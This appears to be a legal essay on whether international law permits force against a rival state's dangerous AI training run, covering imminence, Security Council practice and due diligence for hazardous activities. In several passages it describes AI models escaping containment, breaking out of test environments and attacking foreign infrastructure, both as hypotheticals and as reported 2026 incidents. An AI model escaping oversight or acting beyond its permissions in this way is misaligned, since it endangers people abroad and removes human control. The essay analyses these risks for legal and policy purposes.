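Capability is harder to judge from outside. Inspectors can weigh a country's enriched uranium and calculate roughly how many bombs it would make. The amount of computation in a training run gives some idea of how capable a model will be in general, but it doesn't show whether the model can break into a particular military network. To judge that, a foreign government would need the developers' test results or experience with a very similar model of its own. The four cases assume that other governments have good evidence of a model's capability, which favors a state that wants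 to strike.

For a planned attack, evidence about the third link would be much like the evidence before any war, such as orders to military hackers, reconnaissance of the victim's networks, and troops preparing to exploit the confusion. In Iran's case, Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* found no public sign of "concrete preparations" for a nuclear attack, and therefore no imminent attack even under a broad definition. Hostile speeches are a poor substitute for evidence of preparations. Haque remarks in Just Security's *Indefensible* that humanity would not have survived the Cold War if vile statements could justify force.

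If the government fears that the model will act alone, it needs evidence about the model instead. The government might have records of tests in which the model tried to escape, or know that the developers' controls had failed and that the developers planned to connect the model to the internet anyway. The incidents of 2026 make it plausible that a model would act without permission, but they do not show what a particular unfinished model will do, or when.

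Finally, the government would have to show that its own country was about to suffer grave harm. If its nuclear command network has no connection to the outside world, the government should be able to explain how the model would get in. A state that knows how an attack will work can often defend against it without using force, so the government should also explain why it could not block that route itself.

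### Where the chain breaks in each case

The declared plan comes closest to an imminent attack, because the state has announced its purpose and named the rival it intends to attack. But if the training has six months left, the attack is not close, and the rival can negotiate, go to the Security Council and protect its networks. Schmitt might also doubt that a state with six months to change its mind was irrevocably committed to attacking.

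An attack is more likely to count as imminent near the end of training if the state means to attack at once, because only hours might pass between finishing the model and using it. Governments that accept self-defence against imminent attacks would probably accept the rival using force shortly before completion, provided that nothing short of force would work. On the last-chance account, the rival might be allowed to act somewhat earlier, for instance when the state was about to copy a nearly finished model to hidden sites.

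Deterrence would also reassure the rival less than in the nuclear case. Haque thinks it delusional to believe that Iran would attack Israel with nuclear weapons, because Israel would destroy Iran in return. But in the declared plan, the state intends to disable the weapons its rival would retaliate with.

In the bid for superiority, the third link in the chain is missing because nobody has decided to attack. The last-chance account doesn't remove the need for that link. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Schmitt called the invasion preventive self-defence at best and, more accurately, pure aggression. Heller explains that the legal problem was that Ukraine had not decided to attack Russia, not that it was unable to. A state that expects to fall permanently behind in AI may be right that it will never have a better moment to strike, but that moment is its last chance to prevent an attack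 only if an attack is expected.

In the cases of the peaceful programme and the unregulated company, nobody plans to use the model as a weapon, so training would lead to an attack only if the model acted on its own. In the company's case, the attack may also not be attributable to any state.

### When no human decision remains

Loss of control can also support an argument for acting earlier. Other states can ordinarily wait because the owner of a weapon may decide not to use it. If a model is going to escape and do harm by itself, the harm doesn't depend on anyone deciding to use it. Bombing the original data centre after the escape might achieve little. The end of training could therefore be the last human step towards the harm and the last chance to prevent it.

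Supporters of a ban on superintelligence make an argument of this kind in *Article XII*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It. They cite Article 51 and argue that the "scale and speed" of the danger may require pre-emptive action. Principle 8 partly supports them because it includes the scale of the harm, and Schmitt believes that a state has more leeway when its existence is at stake. They are right that if a state must wait for a hostile decision before it acts, the rule offers no protection against a disaster that nobody decides to cause.

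An attack by a trained model is hard to call imminent partly because the harm is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues describe states that race for a monopoly on superintelligence as "gambling not to cause omnicide", which implies that the omnicide might not happen. Such a risk is far less certain than the unavoidable attack Roscini describes.

Supporters could answer that a small chance of killing everyone is worse than a certainty of killing a few thousand. That is a good reason for caution, but as a test for using force it would permit far too much. It would have allowed every country to bomb the site of the first atomic test in self-defence. Arthur Compton would have accepted a three-in-a-million risk that the test would kill everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so even that risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, more than twice as many as the attacks of 11 September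 2001 caused.

Another objection is that no state has decided to attack. This objection is weaker if, as some think, an armed attack need not be intentional. Imagine that Pakistan had seen a faulty Indian missile, this time with a warhead, about to launch itself. It would be harsh to say that Pakistan could not destroy the missile on the ground merely because India meant no harm. But Pakistan would need to know that this missile was about to launch, not just that India's maintenance was poor. If there were time, Pakistan could instead telephone India, which would also want to stop the launch.

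A government whose own citizens might die in an AI disaster has the same reason to cooperate if it believes the warning, but it may not believe it. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommend keeping narrowly targeted air strikes available as a last resort, partly because some actors may wrongly think that a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial. That worry is realistic, but acting on it would mean one government bombing another over a disagreement about a technical forecast, possibly one on which their scientists also disagreed.

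The same reasoning would justify strikes on many other hazardous projects. A virus could escape from a laboratory, an old reactor near a border could melt down and a badly built dam could burst, all without anybody making a further decision. Neighbouring states often complain about such projects, but they do not normally claim a right to bomb them. Superintelligence may be the only hazard that could kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from the mistake, but an engineered virus might come close, and the state that wanted to strike would be the one estimating the danger.

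Treating the training of a dangerous model as an imminent attack on everyone would hardly make anyone safer. The United States and China could both be training such models, and each could then lawfully bomb the other's data centres. Schmitt notes that there is generally no right to defend oneself against lawful self-defence, so neither country could lawfully shoot down the other's bombers.

The case for imminence would be much stronger if it rested on what a model was already doing. Suppose a model had broken out of its test environment and was getting into the control systems of a foreign power grid, and its operators could not stop it or would not try. The threatened state could then point to a particular danger, a probable victim and a short time to act. If an unintended attack can be an armed attack, this could be an imminent one. The obvious target for a defensive strike would be the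 computers running the model, which might not be the ones that trained it.

### A proposal to change the law

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard argue that states should be allowed to act much earlier, pre-empting some grave threats that are not imminent. In their proposal, AI is the defender's tool for forecasting threats, not the danger itself. "Embodied" in the title refers to AI that controls a robot body.

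They object that the present rules can make a state wait until defence is pointless. Once nuclear missiles are in the air, they say, firing back may be little more than retaliation. They compare a future AI system to a chess engine, which examines long sequences of moves and sometimes finds one that no human player would consider.

Suppose that in 2021 such a system predicts an attack in 2029. Under existing law, force in 2021 could hardly be a last resort, because the state would have eight years to try something else. Grimal and Pollard propose that the system assess necessity as of 2029. If it calculates that every alternative will have failed by then, the state could use force in 2021. The system would first have to verify that the future threat was grave, credible and in breach of Article 2(4), and then establish that force was a last resort. Finally, it would have to confirm that the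 target was military and that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive, taking into account how well the country could recover.

They test this on an imaginary island, Europa, whose enemy, Hegemone, is enlarging its forces, probing Europa's networks and massing troops nearby. They accept that Europa could not lawfully use force today. If Europa had a good enough AI system, they would let the island act once an attack had become inevitable without intervention. They mainly have in mind propaganda that leads other people to use force against Hegemone, which they call "self-defense by proxy". They briefly ask whether the system should also be able to authorise direct force, but do not settle the question.

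Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that most lawyers consider pre-emptive self-defence unlawful, though in places they suggest that some of their proposal may already be lawful. They also concede that current AI is not reliable enough. Roscini doubts that programmers could easily write code for a concept as context-dependent as necessity.

Their proposal would do little for a government worried about a rival's training run. It might cover the declared plan, where there is an unlawful threat to verify. In the bid for superiority, the system would have to predict a decision that the rival's leaders had not yet made. The proposal would not cover the peaceful programme or the unregulated company, because nobody in those cases is threatening force. Chess is also a misleading comparison, because both players can see all the pieces and know how each one moves. The system would have to predict how an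 unfinished model would behave, and that model might be more capable than the system itself.

Grimal and Pollard mention the Soviet early-warning system that wrongly reported five American missiles in the 1980s. The officer on duty distrusted the report, and within minutes it was clear that he was right, because no missiles came. Grimal and Pollard reply that one should not judge future technology by past failures. But if a state strikes in 2021 to prevent an attack in 2029, nobody will find out whether the attack would have happened.

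## What follows when the Security Council calls a weapons programme a threat to the peace?

A government that fears a rival's training run but cannot show that an attack is imminent can take the matter to the Security Council. The Council can act on a "threat to the peace" long before an attack is imminent, and it has applied that idea to the spread of weapons since 1992.

### How Article 39 works

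Under Article 39, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and how to respond. In 1995 Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), challenged the limits of this power by arguing that the Council had no authority to set up the tribunal.

The appeals judges rejected Tadić's argument in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They held that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39, and that a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression. The Council must still respect the purposes and principles of the Charter. The judges did not specify what would breach those limits, partly because Tadić no longer disputed that the situation in Yugoslavia had threatened the peace.

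A state that objects to a finding is unlikely to overturn it. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that it has no general power to review the decisions of UN bodies, although it will consider whether a decision was valid if a case depends on the answer.

After finding a threat to the peace, the Council can take measures without armed force under Article 41; only Article 42 covers military action. The judges in Tadić's case treated the sanctions listed in Article 41 as examples only, so the Council could also create a court. By the same reasoning, it could send inspectors to data centres or forbid the sale of advanced chips to a particular AI programme, and every UN member would have to comply. The Council can also call for provisional measures under Article 40, which the judges compared to a "holding operation". An order to suspend a training run while independent experts tested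 the model would fit that description well.

### A threat without an attacker

Article 39 does not require an attack, a hostile intention or a named victim. The Council has used it for civil wars, including those in Liberia and Somalia. In September 2014, in Resolution 2177, it went further and determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. The outbreak involved no attack, and the worst-affected governments wanted it to end as much as their neighbours did. The Council imposed no sanctions and asked other states to send help.

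A threat to the peace is therefore the only Charter threshold that all four AI cases could meet. Any harm from the peaceful programme would cross borders without anyone sending it, as an epidemic does. The Council would not have to decide whether the developers meant harm, which country would suffer first, or whether an unregulated company's conduct was attributable to its government.

Article 39 also suits weapons programmes because the Council can respond to the dangers they create without proving that anyone has decided to attack. Even if a government never means to use its first nuclear bomb, its neighbours may start building their own, or somebody may steal the nuclear material.

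### From the 1992 summit to Resolution 1540

On 31 January 1992, the UN Security Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. In their joint declaration, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), the leaders stated that the spread of weapons of mass destruction "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". They also promised to work against the spread of technology "related to the research for or production of such weapons", so their concern extended to the stages before a weapon is finished.

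A statement of this kind needs the agreement of all fifteen members, but it does not order anyone to do anything. The British prime minister, John Major, who chaired the meeting, said afterwards that its polite language contained a "hard cutting edge" for use against states that broke their obligations.

The UN Security Council turned the idea into binding law twelve years later. Its *Resolution 1540 (2004)* affirms that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". Chatham House, a British policy institute, traces this wording to the 1992 statement and explains that it allowed the Council to act under Chapter VII of the Charter (Articles 39 to 51).

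Resolution 1540 requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials and technology needed for them. It does not name any country or respond to a particular programme. Some governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the whole world, but the Council adopted the resolution unanimously.

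The Council could use the resolution as a template for dealing with the unregulated company, by requiring every state to regulate large training runs without accusing any of them of an attack. The resolution may already cover some AI models, because the technology that states must control includes anything on a national control list that could be used to design a biological weapon. If a government put a model with that ability on its export control list, it would have a good argument that other states must also keep the model away from terrorists. The resolution would still not cover most training runs, including one whose only danger was loss of control.

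### North Korea and Iran

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later, in Resolution 1718, the Council determined that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security". It ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons, banned trade in heavy arms and froze assets connected with the programme. The two previous resolutions on North Korea had not explicitly mentioned Chapter VII, according to the American Society of International Law's commentary *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*. North Korea had exploded the device on its own territory, and the Council did not call the test an armed attack.

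The Council worded its resolutions on Iran differently. In Resolution 1696, from July 2006, it said only that it was concerned by "the proliferation risks presented by the Iranian nuclear programme". It invoked Article 40 to make Iran's suspension of uranium enrichment mandatory. The judges in the Tadić case had noted great controversy over whether measures under that article are binding, but the Council's wording left little doubt that it intended this one to be.

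Iran kept enriching uranium. In December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which blocked trade in sensitive nuclear equipment and froze the assets of people and organisations supporting the programme, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006). The Council invoked Article 41 but again referred only to "proliferation risks". It never expressly determined that Iran's programme was a threat to the peace.

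This omission is awkward because the Charter requires such a finding before the Council can use Article 41. The usual answer is that the Council made the finding implicitly. It probably left the words out for a political reason. Iraq had been invaded less than four years earlier, and Russia and China had good reason to avoid language that someone might later cite as grounds for war. The sanctions were just as binding without those words. If governments ever wanted to suspend a training run in a country with powerful allies, they might find it easier to agree on similar wording.

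The Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, but Resolution 2231 included a way to bring them back. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the veto, normally a way to block sanctions, could be used to restore them.

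France, Germany and Britain triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, citing Iran's violations of the deal (Arms Control Today, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (Massoud, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*, 2025). On 28 September the UN confirmed that Resolution 1737 and five others had applied again since the previous evening, "in the same manner as they applied before" (AKP, *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*, 2025).

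Iran rejected the announcement in its UN mission's *Letter dated 28 September 2025* (2025), arguing that UN officials had no mandate to declare that the old resolutions were back in force. Russia also considers the snapback illegal. It says the Council finished dealing with Iran's nuclear programme when Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

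The dispute has weakened enforcement. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts meant to monitor the sanctions, although eleven members supported it. The sanctions remain in force, but the experts proposed a year earlier were never approved, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). A Russian veto ended similar monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

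Sanctions are also slow. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017 while under sanctions. A training run may be over in months, so sanctions would be more useful for cutting off the supply of chips to future runs than for stopping one already under way.

### Why a finding does not permit unilateral force

The Council can find a threat to the peace without an armed attack, as it did with Ebola, and such a finding does not trigger the right of self-defence. If every finding let individual states use force, Article 42 would have little purpose, because states would not need the Council to authorise military action.

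The Council guarded against this reading in 2006 by adopting the measures in Resolutions 1718 and 1737 under Article 41, which excludes armed force, and by stating that "further decisions will be required" for any additional measures. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, five months after the sanctions returned, they claimed self-defence.

A Security Council finding could still affect a claim of self-defence. It might support a government's evidence about how dangerous a model was, particularly if the Council had consulted independent experts. But it could also make force harder to justify. If the Council had ordered a pause in training and sent inspectors, a state that bombed the data centre anyway would struggle to show that nothing short of force would work.

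Some governments have argued that earlier Council resolutions permitted them to use force, most importantly for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In Resolution 678, passed in November 1990 after Iraq had occupied Kuwait, the Council authorised Kuwait's allies to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out and restore peace in the area. In Resolution 687, passed in April 1991, it set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its nuclear programme. In Resolution 1441, passed in November 2002, it declared that Iraq was in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences".

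The United States and Britain argued that the ceasefire had depended on Iraq keeping its terms, so a serious breach revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force. Most international lawyers thought that only the Council could decide to restart the war, because it had authorised force in response to the invasion of Kuwait and had set the ceasefire terms itself. The American ambassador had also assured the other members that Resolution 1441 contained no "hidden triggers".

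The resolution said that the Council would meet to consider any further breach. Britain maintained that this required a discussion but not another vote. Its Attorney General, Peter Goldsmith, advised on 7 March 2003 that a reasonable case could be made for relying on the existing resolutions, but that the safest legal course was to get a new one. The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a new resolution, then dropped it when they could not win enough support. An official Dutch inquiry concluded in 2010 that the invasion had no adequate mandate in international law.

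Even if the American and British argument was right, it would not justify bombing a data centre, because it depends on an earlier Security Council decision to authorise force. The Council has never authorised force against an AI programme.

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 comes closer to treating a finding of a threat to the peace as permission to use force. In 1998 the Council had called the situation in Kosovo a threat to peace and security in the region, without authorising force, and some NATO governments cited its resolutions. The Council then rejected, by twelve votes to three, a Russian draft resolution condemning the bombing. The vote shows considerable sympathy for NATO, but it did not authorise the operation. NATO governments also relied heavily on the humanitarian emergency in Kosovo, and a training run that has not yet harmed anyone involves no such emergency.

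### The Council's debates on AI

The Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned of "very serious consequences for global peace and security" from military and civilian uses, according to the Organization for World Peace's *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*. In December 2024 he told the Council that every delay in setting international limits increased the risk, as Global Issues' *Humanity’s fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024) reports. These warnings were his own, and only the Council's members can make a finding under Article 39.

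*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks that summer. "The dangers are real and imminent," he said. An ambassador could accept all of this without thinking that an armed attack was imminent. But the Council can act without an imminent attack, so Bengio's evidence has more legal use there than in an argument about self-defence.

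Bengio asked for cooperation against catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

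The permanent members disagreed more. The United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report says Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to set its own controls, whereas France urged countries to make common rules through the UN.

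Members also disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI at all. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes "diverging views" on the Council's role. The Council has issued a statement urging states to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the statement's careful language to the same divisions. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 study by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the implications of AI for Article 39 "remain underdeveloped".

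The Council discussed technology again on 24 November 2026. Guterres called for independent oversight and for common standards for the most advanced models, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). By then the Council had debated AI for more than three years without finding that AI, or any particular AI programme, was a threat to the peace.

### The veto

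The United States or China could veto a finding that its own programme threatened the peace. Either could also veto such a finding about a programme run by one of its companies. The Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine.

The word "proliferation" also fits the leading AI programmes badly. In the Council's practice, it has mostly meant other countries or private groups acquiring weapons that the permanent members already had. The Council could therefore apply it more easily to a dangerous model that spread to a smaller country than to one that the United States or China was training for the first time.

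A veto does not give other states a right to act in the Council's place. They can take the matter to the General Assembly, which under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution may recommend collective measures when a veto blocks the Council. Those recommendations are not binding, and the resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, so it would not cover force against a training run that was only a threat to the peace.

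A general resolution like 1540 has a better chance of passing, because no permanent member would have to vote for a finding against itself. The United States and China could also agree on limits to training and ask the Council to endorse a snapback, so that neither could veto the penalties for breaking them. But each would have to give up that veto in advance, and in September 2026 the United States was still rejecting international controls altogether.

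## Is dangerous training better treated as a hazardous activity?

A chemical plant near a border can be legal and still endanger people in the next country. International law requires the government to take reasonable care that the plant does no serious harm abroad, whoever owns it and whatever it makes, but does not treat the plant as an attack. The peaceful programme and the unregulated company are more like that plant than an army, because nobody involved means to hurt anyone. The duty applies without a Security Council vote, so neither the United States nor China can veto it. But neglecting the duty does not give other states a right to use force.

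### From smelter fumes to pulp mills

In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice traced this duty to an arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, had damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided that "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. Canada had to make the smelter comply even though it was privately owned. The unregulated company is in a similar position, except that the smelter had been doing measurable damage for years and the company has not yet harmed anyone.

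The *Corfu Channel* case widened the duty beyond pollution. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned approaching ships. The Court said that every state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of others. This precedent is useful for loss of control over an AI model because there may be no attacker to identify.

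In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the Court held that Uruguay had breached a treaty by authorising two mills on the river it shares with Argentina before informing the joint river commission. It found this breach even though Argentina did not prove that the one working mill polluted the river unlawfully, but it refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill. The Court also said that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border.

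### How the 2001 articles define risk

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) set out the duty in much more detail. They apply to activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk causing significant harm in another state. These include activities with "a high probability of causing significant transboundary harm" and those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Many experts would describe the peaceful programme as the second kind.

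This test is far easier to satisfy than the test of imminence. Under the articles, a one in ten chance of catastrophe would easily be enough, and a much smaller chance might be too. Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer ought to have seen, so the developers' own confidence would not settle the matter. An activity can also become risky after it has started. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. A training run might come under the articles partway through, if tests showed that the model was trying to escape.

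The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), which does not bind states. But customary law requires states to meet the basic duty of care and, since *Pulp Mills*, to carry out some form of impact assessment. It is less certain that the more detailed procedures bind states.

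### What a government would have to do before training

The central obligation is due diligence, which means that a government must take all appropriate measures to prevent harm or minimize the risk, but does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. The International Law Commission describes the standard as the care "expected of a good Government". The standard rises with the danger, and it is higher for rich states than for poor ones. The countries that train the largest models are mostly rich, and the danger is about as great as any could be, so they would be held to a very high standard.

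First, the government must require prior authorisation. In the peaceful programme, a science ministry would need its own government's permission to train the model. This would be more than a formality, because the government has to find out what it is authorising. It would also have to approve any major change. One of the Commission's examples is the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity, and handing the research over to AI halfway through a project would surely qualify.

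The government responsible for the unregulated company would have to set up a licensing system and apply it to training runs already under way. It could let the company continue its run while the licence application was pending, but would have to stop the run if it refused the licence. The government would not have to manage the engineers, because its duty regarding private businesses is to make suitable rules and enforce them.

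A government could not excuse itself by saying that it had no AI law to enforce. Britain tried a similar argument after the American Civil War, when the United States sought damages for the *Alabama*, a Confederate warship that had left a British shipyard. Britain had not ordered the harm the ship did, but the tribunal replied that a neutral state has to amend its laws when they are insufficient. In 1986, chemicals from a Sandoz warehouse in Switzerland polluted the Rhine. The Swiss government had not ordered that harm either, but it acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry with due diligence.

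The government must base permission on a risk assessment that covers harm abroad. The developer would normally write it, but the government must have somebody evaluate it and must accept responsibility for the conclusions. For AI, the assessment would have to consider whether the model could escape, what it could do to foreign hospitals or power grids, and how quickly anyone could stop it. This is harder than assessing a pulp mill, because an engineer can predict a new mill's waste from the waste of existing mills, whereas developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it. They would therefore have to assess the risk before the training run and repeat the assessment as the model improved.

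If the assessment finds a significant risk, the government must notify the states that may suffer harm, give them the technical information behind the assessment and wait up to six months for their response before authorising the activity. If the model might escape, it must notify every other state. The Commission suggests that information affecting many states can go through an international organisation. The government may withhold national security information and industrial secrets, which would presumably include the model's weights and most details of its training. But it must still provide as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the possible harm to other states.

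Any of those states can then ask for consultations. Both sides must negotiate in good faith and try to balance their interests, considering among other things the benefits of the activity and whether a safer one could replace it. A government could argue that its model would cure diseases, and a worried neighbour could ask whether a smaller model would do the same. How strictly the neighbour regulates the same activity at home also matters, so the United States or China would have a weak case against the other's training runs if it allowed equally dangerous ones itself.

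The neighbour cannot veto the training run. If the talks fail, the government may authorise it, but it must still take the neighbour's interests into account.

Article 11 applies when a government has notified nobody, as would be likely with the unregulated company. A state with reasonable grounds for concern can send a documented explanation and demand consultations, though the Commission says it needs more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". During the consultations, the government must, if asked, take feasible measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Of these rules, this comes closest to a right to demand a pause in training, but it is doubtful whether customary law goes so far.

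If a model escaped, the government would have to warn other states without delay, and it should already have prepared an emergency plan. It could do neither unless it had required the company to report escapes.

### What the climate opinion adds

Greenhouse gases, like an escaped model, can harm every country at once. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent harm covers global environmental concerns, rejecting some governments' argument that it applies only when pollution crosses directly from one state into another. The Court also held that the duty applies even where many states and companies contribute to a danger and nobody can say exactly how much each has added. By analogy, a government could not defend a reckless training programme by saying that several other countries were running one too.

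The Court also said that due diligence includes risk assessments, notification and consultation where appropriate, and measures that take account of science and international standards. States must enforce their rules as well as adopt them. They must do more as the harm becomes more probable and more serious.

The Court called the standard for the climate "stringent", relying on the fact that decades of work by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had "indisputably established" the risk. Scientists have not reached any such agreement on the risk that AI will escape human control, which weakens the case for applying the same standard to AI, as its critics would like. The opinion is also about the environment, and a model that shut down hospitals would harm people without polluting anything. The opinion gives good guidance on what care means once a duty exists, but it does not show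 a duty to prevent harm by software.

### Can software have "physical consequences"?

The 2001 articles cover harm only if it results from an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary, social and economic policy, such as a rise in interest rates that ruins a neighbour's exporters. Its commentary also requires the activity itself to have a physical quality and the harm to result from that quality.

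The Commission illustrates this with a stockpile of weapons. Storing weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in war, so the articles do not cover the danger of an attack. They do cover the danger that the explosives will blow up by accident. A state's use of a model against a rival, as in the declared plan, is like firing the weapons, while loss of control is more like an accidental explosion.

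The resemblance is incomplete because a warehouse explodes due to its physical contents, while a model is dangerous because of what its weights enable a computer to do. The same weights would be just as dangerous on different chips in another building. A data centre's physical effects are heat, noise and the use of water and electricity, none of which will disable a foreign hospital. Read strictly, the articles do not cover an escaped model.

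One could answer that all software runs on physical machines, and that a model that opened a dam's gates would drown people just as a burst dam would. This interpretation depends more on whether the resulting harm is physical than on how it began. It would still exclude interest rates, which was the main purpose of the limit. But it is hard to reconcile with the commentary, and it would leave some gaps. A model that caused a banking collapse would do little physical harm. If a cult used a model's advice to make a pathogen, the physical danger would come from the cult's laboratory.

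A government with a complaint about AI would therefore do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*, which does not require physical consequences. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that states "arguably" have a duty of care when they allow AI agents on their territory. On this view, the duty covers harm to other states and to companies and individuals in them, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it.

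The word "arguably" is necessary because Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule of due diligence for cyberspace, and the UN's norm on the subject is voluntary. *Corfu Channel* also concerns what a state "knowingly" allows, and the unregulated company's government may know little about the training. But the Court inferred Albania's knowledge from the close watch Albania kept on the channel. After the incidents of 2026, a government that hosted a leading AI company could hardly claim not to know of the danger.

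### The precautionary argument

The precautionary principle allows, and perhaps requires, a government to act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that the danger exists. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states are already obliged to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

Druzin and colleagues accept that nobody knows how likely extinction is and that scientists disagree about whether the threat is real. They start from Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They recall that small island states were already asking for action in 1991, when scientists were less sure about the causes of climate change. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," said Robert van Lierop,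 Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN.

They then have to show that the principle applies outside environmental law, and they point to treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Its wider application is disputed. They themselves cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law, and the scholar Arie Trouwborst, who limits the principle to the environment.

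Druzin and colleagues have to show that precaution obliges states to act and does not merely permit it. Their best authority is a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, in which judges of the law of the sea tribunal said that due diligence extends to "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. James Crawford, a leading international lawyer, described the principle more cautiously as one that can justify regulation. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to have to prove that their products are safe, but concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice refused in *Pulp Mills* to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach. A rule about products would in any case come too late for a model that escaped during training, before it became a product.

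Finally, they rely on the right to life, partly because human rights courts can already hear complaints. The European Court of Human Rights used the precautionary principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), when it held that Romania had failed to assess industrial risks and inform the public. That case was about the right to private and family life, and the applicants were in Romania. People in other countries would find it harder to sue. In 2024 the court rejected an attempt by young people in Portugal to hold other European states responsible for the effects of their emissions.

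Critics such as John McGinnis object that regulation would sacrifice benefits that AI is certain to bring, such as medicines, to prevent a speculative existential disaster. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a fair answer about policy, but Sunstein's recommendation about how governments should regulate is not evidence of what international law requires.

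The modest version of the argument is convincing. If a government must exercise due diligence anyway, it cannot ignore credible warnings just because experts disagree. But courts and states have not accepted the broader claim that international law already contains a general duty to prevent extinction by AI.

Neither version helps a government justify bombing a data centre. The duty would fall on the state where the training takes place, and uncertainty would be a reason for that state to regulate its own developers, not for another state to attack them. Koh and Walton (2026) also call for regulation, arguing in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a Yale professor, was the US State Department's Legal Adviser from 2009 to 2013.

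### Remedies that stop short of force

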